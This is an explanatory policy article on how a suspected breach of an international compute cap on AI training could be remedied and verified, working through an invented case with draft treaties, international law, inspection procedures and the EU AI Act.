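# Remedying a breach of an agreement on AI systems or compute, and verifying the remedy when inspection is impossible

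## What counts as a breach and as a remedy, and which agreements exist

Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) can limit how large a model a party trains, what the party uses it for, or how many specialised chips it runs without oversight. A breach is conduct that breaks such a rule. A remedy is an act that ends the breach, undoes its effects or prevents its repetition. For example, a state or company might halt a training run, delete a model, retrain it, or give up hardware. Checking that a remedy is real is hard because a model is a file that its holder can copy, and because states and companies keep their data centres and best models secret. The inspected party is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the state, agency or joint body that checks it. No international agreement with binding limits on AI training is in force, so the evidence on remedies comes from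 draft treaties, regulators' deletion orders, technical experiments and arms control.

### An invented case

Suppose States A and B belong to an agreement that bars its parties from training a model with more than 1e24 floating-point operations, or FLOP (1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). State B suspects State A of using 5e24 FLOP to train a model on 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that treaty drafters use as a reference. The breach is only suspected until someone with the authority to make a finding does so.

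FLOP measure the amount of arithmetic in a training run, the process that sets a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, was drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It counts any computation that optimises the weights as part of a training run, including later fine-tuning of a finished model. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that low-precision operations should count for less. To close this loophole, the draft uses either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

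A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. One H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform at most 9.9e18. At that speed the suspected run would last just under six days, but real runs reach only part of the peak. At 40 percent, assumed here for illustration, the run would last about fifteen days and cross the cap towards the end of the third day. The run's size is realistic, since Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5e24 FLOP.

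Checking starts from a declaration, the inspected party's own statement of its chips, training runs or models. A hash commitment makes a declaration harder to rewrite later. The inspected party puts a file, such as the weights from a declared run, through a public function that turns it into a short string, and hands over only the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, and changing a single digit in the file changes the string. If State A hands over the string in March and gives the verifier access to the file in June, the verifier can recompute the string and see whether State A has altered the file. This method can't check files for which State A never handed over a string, such as the weights from a secret run.

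### What international law asks of a state in breach

If a treaty does not have its own rules on remedies, the general law of state responsibility applies. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this law in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts cite many of them as customary law.

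Under article 30, the responsible state must "cease that act, if it is continuing", and must offer "appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, if circumstances so require". Article 31 adds a duty to make "full reparation for the injury caused". Under article 34, reparation takes the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction, and a state may have to combine them. In the invented case, the duties would be roughly as follows.

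| Duty | Article | What State A might do |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation | 30(a) | Stop the run, if it is still going |
| Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition | 30(b) | Accept closer monitoring, or give up chips |
| Restitution | 35 | Delete the weights and every copy |
| Compensation | 36 | Pay for damage that State B can express in money, including lost profits |
| Satisfaction | 37 | Acknowledge the breach, express regret or apologise formally |

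The remedy State B can demand depends partly on whether the training run has ended. Under article 14, a breach that consists of a completed act does not continue merely because its effects do. If the agreement bans only training, State A can argue after day fifteen that it has nothing left to cease, and that the weights on its servers are an effect. State B would then have to ask for deletion as restitution, which article 35 describes as a duty to "re-establish the situation which existed before the wrongful act was committed". State A would not owe restitution that is materially impossible, or whose burden is "out of all proportion" to its benefit over compensation. The impossibility exception would not cover the weights, which can be deleted, but it would cover what engineers learned from the run. Drafters can avoid State A's argument that it has nothing to cease by banning possession and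 use of an over-limit model as well as its training.

Compensation is a poor remedy here because it covers the damage to State B but not the advantage to State A. A model that has not yet harmed anyone may be very valuable to its owner without causing State B a loss it can quantify. Negotiators who want a remedy to remove the gain must rely on restitution or write that remedy into the agreement.

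All these duties also apply only if a state has committed a wrongful act. The Commission's articles do not oblige State A to halt a run because State B is suspicious, or give State B a right to inspect. The agreement therefore needs a separate clause to provide for a precautionary pause, meaning a halt demanded while a suspicion is under investigation.

If a company did the training, article 8 attributes its conduct to the state only where the state instructed, directed or controlled it. MIRI's draft agreement avoids this limit by requiring each party not to permit over-limit runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which makes State A responsible for its own failure to prevent the run. The company itself is subject to domestic law.

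### Material breach and the end of the treaty

State B could also invoke article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which covers material breach. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of "a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Exceeding the central cap fivefold would very likely qualify.

If one state commits a material breach of a two-state treaty, the other may invoke it "as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending its operation", wholly or in part. If the treaty has more parties, the others can suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. Any other party can suspend its own performance if the treaty is the kind in which such a breach "radically changes the position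 of every party". A cap on training is probably that kind of treaty, because each party's restraint makes sense only while the others also hold back.

Article 60 gives State B little beyond leverage, because suspending the cap also frees State A from it and doesn't delete any weights. The procedure is also slow. Article 65 requires written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, at least three months for objections, while the suspected run takes about two weeks. Of the two states that matter most here, only China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the text as customary law.

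### What exists as of December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026, for Reuters) described plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office. Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a standing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, along with "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) sets the American text beside the Chinese State Council's, and the two are almost the same apart from the name for AI.

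*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would call for using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for passing those reports to each other.

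Under the fact sheet, the next exchange was due by November. Whether it took place depends on what counts as an exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. Press accounts of the summit mention no separate session of officials under the dialogue's name.

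The summit's results on AI were thin. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". A day later he spoke of "joint guardrails", and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that their content, timing and application were unknown. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI that stays under human control.

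Only one statement resembles a rule. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that both leaders agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. This concerns the use of AI in war, not training runs or chips. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported before the summit that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working, and the reports from Shenzhen do not settle the question. The announced terms contain no limit on computing power, no duty to declare anything and no procedure for handling a breach.

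The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even less binding. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might well find that a company has breached the accord, but the reported terms include no procedure for responding to a breach.

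### The draft treaties

Procedures for handling a breach exist only in proposals that no government has adopted, and the proposals differ on what would count as a breach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the amounts of training compute at which they would start to regulate a model. These range from 1e21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) through 1e23 (Bilge) and 1e24 (Trager and colleagues) to 1e25 (the campaign group PauseAI). By compute alone, State A's suspected run would fall below PauseAI's threshold, but under Bilge's draft it would be lawful only inside a joint international laboratory. Before one party can accuse another of a breach, the parties need to agree on a threshold and on how to count compute.

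MIRI's draft is the most useful for working through the invented case because it combines numerical limits with chip monitoring and a dispute procedure. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, which MIRI expects would kill everyone. The draft has two versions. The web version accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and would create the International Superintelligence Agency, a new body open to all parties. The version Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies instead on a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to do the monitoring.

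The numbers are the same in both. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip) must be in a declared and monitored facility. Three thresholds then apply to training. The times in the table again assume that chips run at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Threshold | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | Larger runs need a report in advance, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 42 minutes |
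| 1e23 FLOP | No larger run on an already trained model | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 1e24 FLOP | No larger run at all | 5 years | 3 days |

The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. Someone with 16 chips would need five years to reach the banned amount of training, whereas State A's cluster would reach it in three days, which is less than the five days a state has to answer an inquiry under the draft's dispute procedure. The middle threshold also limits remedies, because retraining a forbidden model to make it harmless counts as a training run on an existing model. Under this draft, State A could use at most 1e23 FLOP for that retraining, a fiftieth of the original run, unless the monitoring body made an exception.

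Two other provisions affect whether a breach is found. Under the web draft, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". State B therefore need not prove what State A intended, and the overrun counts as a violation of the treaty's main prohibition, which strengthens any claim of material breach. The head of the agency may also change the training thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, when delay would be a security risk. A state can breach only an obligation that binds it at the time (article 13 of the Commission's articles), so the verifier would have to establish which limit applied on each day of the run.

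*If Anyone Builds It* says that its authors are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages. The second stage in MIRI's *Summary* of the report includes secure communication channels between senior American and Chinese officials, which is close to what the two governments announced in September. Verifiable limits on training come in a later stage.

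The choice between the two versions matters most when the suspect is powerful. The web draft's Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a simple majority can approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site). In the coalition version, according to MIRI, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by unanimous consensus. Read literally, that would let either state block an inspection of its own cluster or a finding against itself. To offset this, the drafters have each state also verify the other with its own intelligence services, so in a dispute between them the verifier would probably be the rival state, without access to the site.

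## The first days after a suspected breach

State B's first evidence will probably be ambiguous. A satellite might record more heat from State A's data centre than the declared work should produce, or an employee might report a training run that she has only heard about from a colleague. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways for a verifier to respond to such evidence, from least to most severe. It is a working paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and has not yet been formally peer reviewed. No government has tried these responses on an AI agreement.

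### From a question to a penalty

The mildest response is a request for clarification, which has very little downside. It can settle cases that have an innocent explanation State A can document, such as a faulty power meter or a job logged under the wrong date, but not cases in which State A has prepared a convincing lie.

Arms control treaties often gave the job of handling suspected breaches to a standing body of experts from both sides. Baker and colleagues quote Allan Krass, who argued in 1985 that such a commission should deal "promptly and objectively with any ambiguities, misunderstandings or technical violations". The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission under their 1972 treaty on missile defences. It gave them a private place to raise doubts, but it could not force an admission. American officials complained for years about a radar at Krasnoyarsk,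 and the Soviet government conceded only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can open a focused investigation, concentrating its ordinary methods on the suspicious site or staff. For example, it might interview more employees, sample more chips and workloads, or assign more analysts and satellites. Doing this everywhere would cost too much. Baker and colleagues think the expense also gives the inspected party a reason to keep its declarations in order. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, similarly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's whole physical inventory. A focused investigation either turns up clearer evidence or weakens the suspicion.

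More intrusive checks would reveal some of State A's secrets. A compliance test can be built to return only a yes or no. With State A's cooperation, it could return more, but even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some training data. The two sides could also let more people read State A's declarations, starting with State A's own most relevant employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier reading the code. Reading the code would answer many questions that a yes or no can't, such as what a declared job was designed to do, but State A could not take back what the inspectors learned.

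In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that State A turn off some or all of its clusters as a precaution. A pause would assure the verifier that the declared clusters aren't continuing a breach, but it wouldn't rule out a hidden cluster or show what the chips did before the pause. Baker and colleagues warn that the economic cost would be high. At $2 an hour for an H100, the price they use in another calculation, halting State A's 10,000 chips for a week would waste about $3.4 million of computing time, not counting any losses to customers.

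The web draft from If Anyone Builds It has a similar clause. If the agency decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some chips, their owner must power them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they are off. The agency would not need to find a breach first.

The last option is a partial penalty. When evidence falls short of proof, the enforcing parties impose part of the full penalty, or impose it with some probability. This does not establish whether a breach occurred. It is meant to deter a state from building a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones, as State A might do by splitting a forbidden run into pieces and preparing an excuse for each. However, it will sometimes punish innocent parties. Like a precautionary pause, a partial penalty needs its own clause in the agreement.

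### How fast the drafts would move

MIRI's web draft sets deadlines for the early steps. State A must acknowledge State B's inquiry within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the clarification does not resolve the matter, State B can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. State A must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

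The November 2025 version keeps all four numbers. Article XI, on disputes, also keeps the measures available after a finding, from extra monitoring to sanctions. The differences are in article X, on inspections. The council needs consensus to change the limit of 20 as well as to approve an inspection. A new paragraph requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China for their own verification.

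Both versions borrow from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved this because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. An annex to the convention, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out what happens at the site.

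| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to clarify | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| Council's role in an inspection | A majority must approve | All members must approve | Three quarters of members can stop it within 12 hours |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the call | Within 24 hours of the call | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country |
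| Inspectors | Agency officials whom both sides approve | Inspectors whom both sides approve | Staff whom the Director-General picks, none from either state |
| Yearly limit | 20 per party | 20 per party | None |

Even the faster deadlines are slow for the invented case. Suppose State B notices the run at the end of its first day and asks for clarification. State A can wait until the end of day six to explain itself. Inspectors might enter on day seven if the council approved at once, but the drafts set no deadline for its decision. By day seven the run would have used about 2.4e24 FLOP, more than twice the cap. State B could move faster under article X, which lets any party request an inspection upon "credible information" without waiting for clarification. With strong evidence and a willing council, inspectors could arrive on day three, around the time the run crosses the cap.

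The voting rule probably matters more than the deadlines. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it, and neither the requesting state nor the suspect may vote. Blocking an inspection on a council of fifteen would take twelve votes. If the council had only the United States and China as members, nobody could block an inspection that either requested of the other. Drafters who want to keep the two-member council could copy this rule to remove the suspect's veto.

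They could also copy the chemical treaty's rule on choosing inspectors. MIRI's drafts let the suspect approve the team, which gives it a way to stall. Arab News' *Syria accused of flouting Chemical Weapons Convention at UN* described a similar dispute, in which Syria refused a visa to one inspector, whom its ambassador accused of lacking objectivity. MIRI proposes keeping a list of approved inspectors in advance. That would work if the parties agreed on the list before any dispute began and nobody could strike out names afterwards.

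The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, though it must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. This right would not transfer to an AI agreement, because inspectors can still look for nerve agent by sampling air and soil but would need the computers to look for a training run. An AI agreement would have to replace the right with a way to test files without reading them.

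### An inspection right that nobody used

By April 2020, the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for 23 years and no state had requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that a state making such a request would have no precedent to follow. Two years earlier, a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter had killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria.

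The right has probably not been used since then. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had found dozens of undeclared munitions that May. The team was checking Syria's declaration with the support of the authorities that replaced the Assad government, so it had no obvious need for a challenge inspection.

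The treaty's terms may explain some of states' reluctance. A state that requests an inspection must set out the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The suspect can keep inspectors out of the site for four and a half days after they land. If they find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared, and the council may consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. MIRI's 24-hour rule would leave less time for a clean-up but would not solve the other problems. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating even if no state uses it, but it is hard to measure how much.

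### Most alarms will be false

False alarms could use up much of the limit of 20 inspections. Suppose a verifier checks 200 clusters every month, and each check has a 0.5 percent chance of flagging a compliant cluster. That makes 2,400 checks and 12 false alarms a year. If a real breach happens once every two years and the checks catch 90 percent of breaches, that adds 0.45 real alarms a year. Only 3.6 percent of all alarms are then real. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar wherever breaches are much rarer than checks.

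If all 200 clusters belonged to one party and every alarm led to a challenge inspection, the verifier would use about 12 of its 20 inspections. A false-alarm rate above roughly 0.8 percent would exhaust the limit. State A's run could also start and finish between two monthly checks. But weekly checks with the same error rate would produce 52 false alarms a year, and the verifier would run out of inspections by mid-May. State A could also provoke a few harmless alarms in the spring to use up the inspections, then begin its forbidden run in the summer.

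The verifier can avoid this by saving the 20 challenge inspections for hidden sites, which it can't enter any other way. Under the web draft, declared clusters are already subject to continuous on-site checks, so an alarm there should lead to questions and a focused investigation instead.

Simple first steps also make the remaining alarms more credible. If requests for clarification cleared nine in ten false alarms and no real breaches, 27 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. A focused investigation of those alarms that did equally well would raise this to 79 percent. Both assumptions are optimistic, because a state that has broken the rules will have an answer ready. If the verifier wrongly closed half of the real cases at the clarification stage, only 16 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. The verifier should therefore give a case lower priority after a plausible answer,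 but close it only if State A supports the answer with records that the verifier can check.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to demand a pause at every alarm. The verifier would halt about 27 compliant clusters for each one in breach. If each compliant cluster had 10,000 H100s and stood idle for a week, the wasted computing would be worth roughly $90 million per real breach interrupted. People who believe that a forbidden model could kill everyone would gladly pay that. The harder problem is political. A state that repeatedly has to halt its clusters over false alarms will suspect its rival of using alarms to slow it down, and may stop complying.

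Waiting is also risky, because State A crosses the cap in three days. A reasonable compromise is to demand an immediate pause only when two independent kinds of evidence, such as power readings and a whistleblower's report, point to a breach, and to limit the pause to the suspected job or cluster. The agreement should set this test in advance, because two rivals are unlikely to agree on one within those three days.

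### Evidence comes before deletion

Deleting the suspect model immediately to show good faith would be a mistake for State A, even if it is innocent. The verifier could no longer establish how large the run was or what the model could do, and State A would lose files that might have cleared it. State B would have no way to tell whether State A had acted in good faith or destroyed evidence. Iraq had this problem after 1991, when it destroyed weapons without inspectors present and then struggled for years to prove it had done so.

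State A should first keep its logs, the records of which jobs ran on which chips and how much power they drew. The verifier can use these to estimate how much computation took place. State A also needs to keep its checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. The final weights alone aren't enough, because a verifier needs two successive checkpoints, along with the code and data, to rerun the training between them and check whether it produces the second.

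Hash commitments are the quickest way to protect the evidence. State A can hash its logs, code and checkpoints and give State B the hashes within hours of State B's notice. These hashes would show only that State A had not altered the files since the notice. Hashes from before the dispute are stronger evidence, because State A committed to them before it knew what State B would ask about.

The verifier also needs to reach the staff. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared run on a known cluster: the engineers who did the work, the officials who ordered it, the staff who manage the cluster, and anyone who helped fool the monitoring. For a hidden cluster, they add construction workers and the suppliers of chips and power. State A could leave people off its list of staff or send impostors, so the verifier should compare the list with published research and with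 the usual headcount for such work. MIRI's drafts forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and void any contract that would silence them.

All this has to begin on the first day. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could store users' data for only a short time, perhaps days, especially when no discrepancy has appeared. The records might then be deleted before State A's five days to provide clarification are over. A request for clarification should therefore include an order to stop routine deletion immediately. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds only about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model. Confidentiality is a stronger objection than cost, because the data may include medical records or classified intelligence. State A could keep such data encrypted on its own territory, or the verifier could pick a random sample from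 a list of hashes and have State A store only the data in that sample.

Articles X and XI of MIRI's drafts contain no order to preserve logs and weights. Elsewhere, the web draft forbids destroying AI chips without oversight, and a similar rule for logs and weights would fill the gap. The closest precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention is exit monitoring. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors can later check the traffic themselves. MIRI's drafts go further, letting officials inspect people as well as vehicles during the 24 hours before access. Neither measure covers files sent over a network, so an AI agreement would also need a record of outgoing data.

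A badly planned pause can also destroy evidence, because chips lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off. State A should save a checkpoint, hash it and copy the logs before it shuts anything down. If State B considers the model too dangerous for State A to keep, the two sides could lock one copy in storage that neither can open alone, and delete the others under supervision.

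## Choosing a remedy that undoes what the breach gained

Once the evidence is safe, State A can offer a remedy. State B then has to judge how much of the gain from the breach State A would keep. Deleting only the model would leave State A with the other files from the training run and the chips used for it.

### What a forbidden run leaves behind

Halting a training run leaves a partly trained model. If State A stopped on day ten, its latest checkpoint would already have received about 3.4e24 FLOP of training, more than three times the cap, and State A could resume from it at any time. The web draft from If Anyone Builds It requires a party that discovers an over-limit run to report and halt it, and allows the run to resume only with the agency's approval. But the draft's article on training has no rule for what happens to the checkpoints.

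A finished training run leaves behind the weights and any copies of them. The weights of gpt-oss-120B, whose run was about as large as State A's, take up roughly 60 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

State A may also have used the model to train others. In distillation, a developer has a strong model produce many answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. This takes little computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 30 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of the forbidden model's output would therefore take about 1.8e21 FLOP. That is below the 1e22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft first requires a report, and 16 H100s could do it in just over three days. The smaller model would be weaker than the original, but State A would still have it after the original was deleted.

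The data is also valuable. State A may have spent longer collecting and cleaning it than doing the run, and the forbidden model may have generated some of it. The engineers have learned which settings worked and which experiments failed. The cluster works as well as it did before. If State A has released the model, it also has customers and revenue, and some customers may hold copies of the model.

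### What each remedy removes

The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each remedy works, since none has been tried under an agreement on AI. The costs are based on $2 an hour for an H100, as before, and a purchase price of about $31,000. The purchase price is calculated from MIRI's web draft, which notes that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

| Remedy | What it removes | How reversible it is | How well a verifier can check it | Main cost |
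|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Further progress on the run | State A can restart within hours | Well at a declared cluster, badly if there may be a hidden one | $480,000 a day for 10,000 H100s |
| Deletion | The weights, and any copies and derived models that State A hands over | Irreversible if no copy survives, though State A can train the model again | Well for a known disk, badly for copies elsewhere | About $7 million of computing, plus the model's value |
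| Retraining | A forbidden skill, or the influence of forbidden data | Further training may bring the skill back | Partly, by testing the model | Anything up to a complete new run |
| Surrender of hardware | The ability to repeat the run quickly | Reversible if the holder returns the chips | Well, by counting chips, unless State A has others | Use of the chips |
| Destruction of hardware | The same ability, until State A buys more chips | Irreversible | Well, if inspectors watch | $31,000 a chip |
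| Added monitoring | Nothing, but it makes a second breach harder to hide | State A can expel the monitors | Well, because State B would notice an expulsion | Exposure of secrets |
| Withdrawal from service | Customers' access and State A's revenue | State A can relaunch within hours | Well for a public service, badly for internal use | Lost revenue |

A reversible remedy is better while the breach is only suspected, because State A may be innocent. After a finding of breach, State B should prefer remedies that State A can't easily undo. For example, State A could lock up its chips during the investigation, then get them back if it is cleared or have them destroyed if it is found in breach.

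State A also needs to combine remedies. Withdrawing the model from service would hurt a company that sells it, but a military laboratory could keep using it privately. A pause combined with deletion would stop the run and remove the weights but leave the chips available for another attempt. None of the remedies removes what the engineers know.

Article XI of MIRI's web draft lists the responses available once the Executive Council has found a violation. They are extra monitoring or restrictions, giving up AI hardware, sanctions, and "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. Oddly, the list omits deleting the model. Since these are only actions the council "may" take, it could probably order deletion anyway, but drafters would do better to write it in.

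### How long a repeat would take

The time to repeat a run equals its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieves. At 40 percent of peak, State A's 10,000 H100s would again need about 15 days, and the computing would cost about $7 million at $2 a chip-hour. If State A deletes the model but keeps the cluster, it loses only the time and money needed to repeat the run.

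Giving up chips lengthens the delay, as the next table shows.

| H100s that State A keeps | Time to repeat 5e24 FLOP | Time to reach the 1e24 cap | Price of the chips given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 days | 3 days | None |
| 5,000 | 29 days | 6 days | $156 million |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 29 days | $281 million |
| 400 | 1 year | 10 weeks | $300 million |
| 16 | 25 years | 5 years | $312 million |

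Giving up the first 5,000 chips costs State A $156 million but gains State B only two more weeks. Giving up the next 4,600 costs slightly less and gains State B another eleven months. A partial surrender that sounds generous may therefore achieve very little, so State B should judge an offer by how many chips State A will keep.

The delay State B needs depends on how fast it can respond. Under MIRI's drafts, inspectors might arrive six days after State B first asks for an explanation. In that time, State A could reach twice the cap with 10,000 chips, but only about a fifth of it with 1,000. If State B also monitors the remaining chips, it has a realistic chance of stopping a second run before that run exceeds the cap.

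These figures hold only if State A has no chips outside the suspected cluster. If it owns another 100,000 H100s or can rent them abroad, losing 10,000 would hardly slow it down. The calculation has to include every chip State A could use, so a remedy involving hardware also needs a reliable declaration of the chips outside the cluster.

### Offsetting what the engineers learned

State A's engineers can't give back what they learned from the run. If those lessons let them reach the same capability with half the computing, they could replace the deleted model in about a week. If they needed only a fifth, they could train an equally capable model with 1e24 FLOP, without exceeding the cap. Scher and colleagues describe the same problem for AI in general, where a fixed amount of training produces more capable models as algorithms and data improve.

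The most direct way to offset this is a lower cap for State A alone. If the lessons cut the computing it needs by a factor of two, halving the cap to 5e23 FLOP would leave State A able to build roughly what it could lawfully build before. Article XI's "restrictions on AI activities" would cover such a cap. The right factor is hard to determine. State A could train small models by its old and new methods, and the verifier could compare how much computing each method needed to reach the same score. However, State A could leave its best ideas out of the test, and an improvement in small models doesn't always carry over to large ones. The parties will probably have to negotiate an estimate.

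A longer pause would help only if State A's rivals can use the time. If the run put State A six months ahead, a six-month pause would let other countries catch up, provided they can keep developing. Under MIRI's drafts nobody may do so, and State A would still have the same advantage when the pause ended.

State A could instead share what it learned with State B. This might suit an agreement meant to preserve a balance between rivals, because neither would be ahead. It would make things worse under an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, because two states would then know how to build one. Article VIII of MIRI's web draft forbids parties from sharing banned research.

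Article IX of the web draft would also let the agency monitor the people who hold the knowledge, by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. There may be few enough of these people to track. The draft cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a leading model. Tracking their employment would be intrusive, though, and wouldn't prevent them from teaching colleagues.

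After a finding, a reasonable offer in the invented case might have these parts:

- State A deletes the weights, the checkpoints and every model trained on their outputs.
- It puts 9,000 of the 10,000 chips out of use for a year.
- It accepts a cap of 5e23 FLOP on its own runs.
- It lets the verifier interview the engineers and monitor the remaining 1,000 chips.

Even if the lessons had halved the computing needed, those 1,000 chips would take more than ten weeks to reproduce the deleted model. State A would object that idling 9,000 chips for a year costs about $158 million, over twenty times the computing cost of the run. State B could reply that the price of the run is a poor measure of the model's value. State A's objection would be stronger if the breach had been accidental, such as a run that passed the cap because an engineer miscounted. Deletion and closer monitoring might then be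 enough.

### Making an offer binding under the EU's AI Act

An offer is worth more if State A can't quietly abandon it. The European Union's AI Act has a procedure for this, although the Act binds companies rather than states. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to take measures to comply with certain duties or reduce a risk. It may also ask them to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

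The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company's model poses a systemic risk (one large enough to affect the whole EU market), the company can offer commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk. The Commission can then issue a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, so a company that had trained State A's model would not automatically qualify to offer such commitments.

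Although the Commission only "requests" measures, Article 101 allows it to fine a company that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must also take binding commitments into account when it sets a fine, which gives a company a reason to offer them early.

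The Commission added procedural rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). In urgent cases, it can order interim measures after a prima facie finding of an infringement, including keeping a model off the market. It can also reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or obtained the closure by giving incomplete or misleading information. A treaty on AI could usefully copy both rules, to allow precautionary measures and to deal with remedies that later turn out to be false.

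Article 93 does less to undo the gains from a breach. Its three market measures affect whether others can obtain the model, so the company could keep the weights, the data and the chips. The Act's definition of recalling an AI system even includes returning it to its provider. Article 93 would have little effect on a forbidden model that the company used only internally, unless the Commission requested its deletion as a way of reducing risk. The Commission could make that request only after an evaluation had raised serious concern, and using the power this way would be legally untested.

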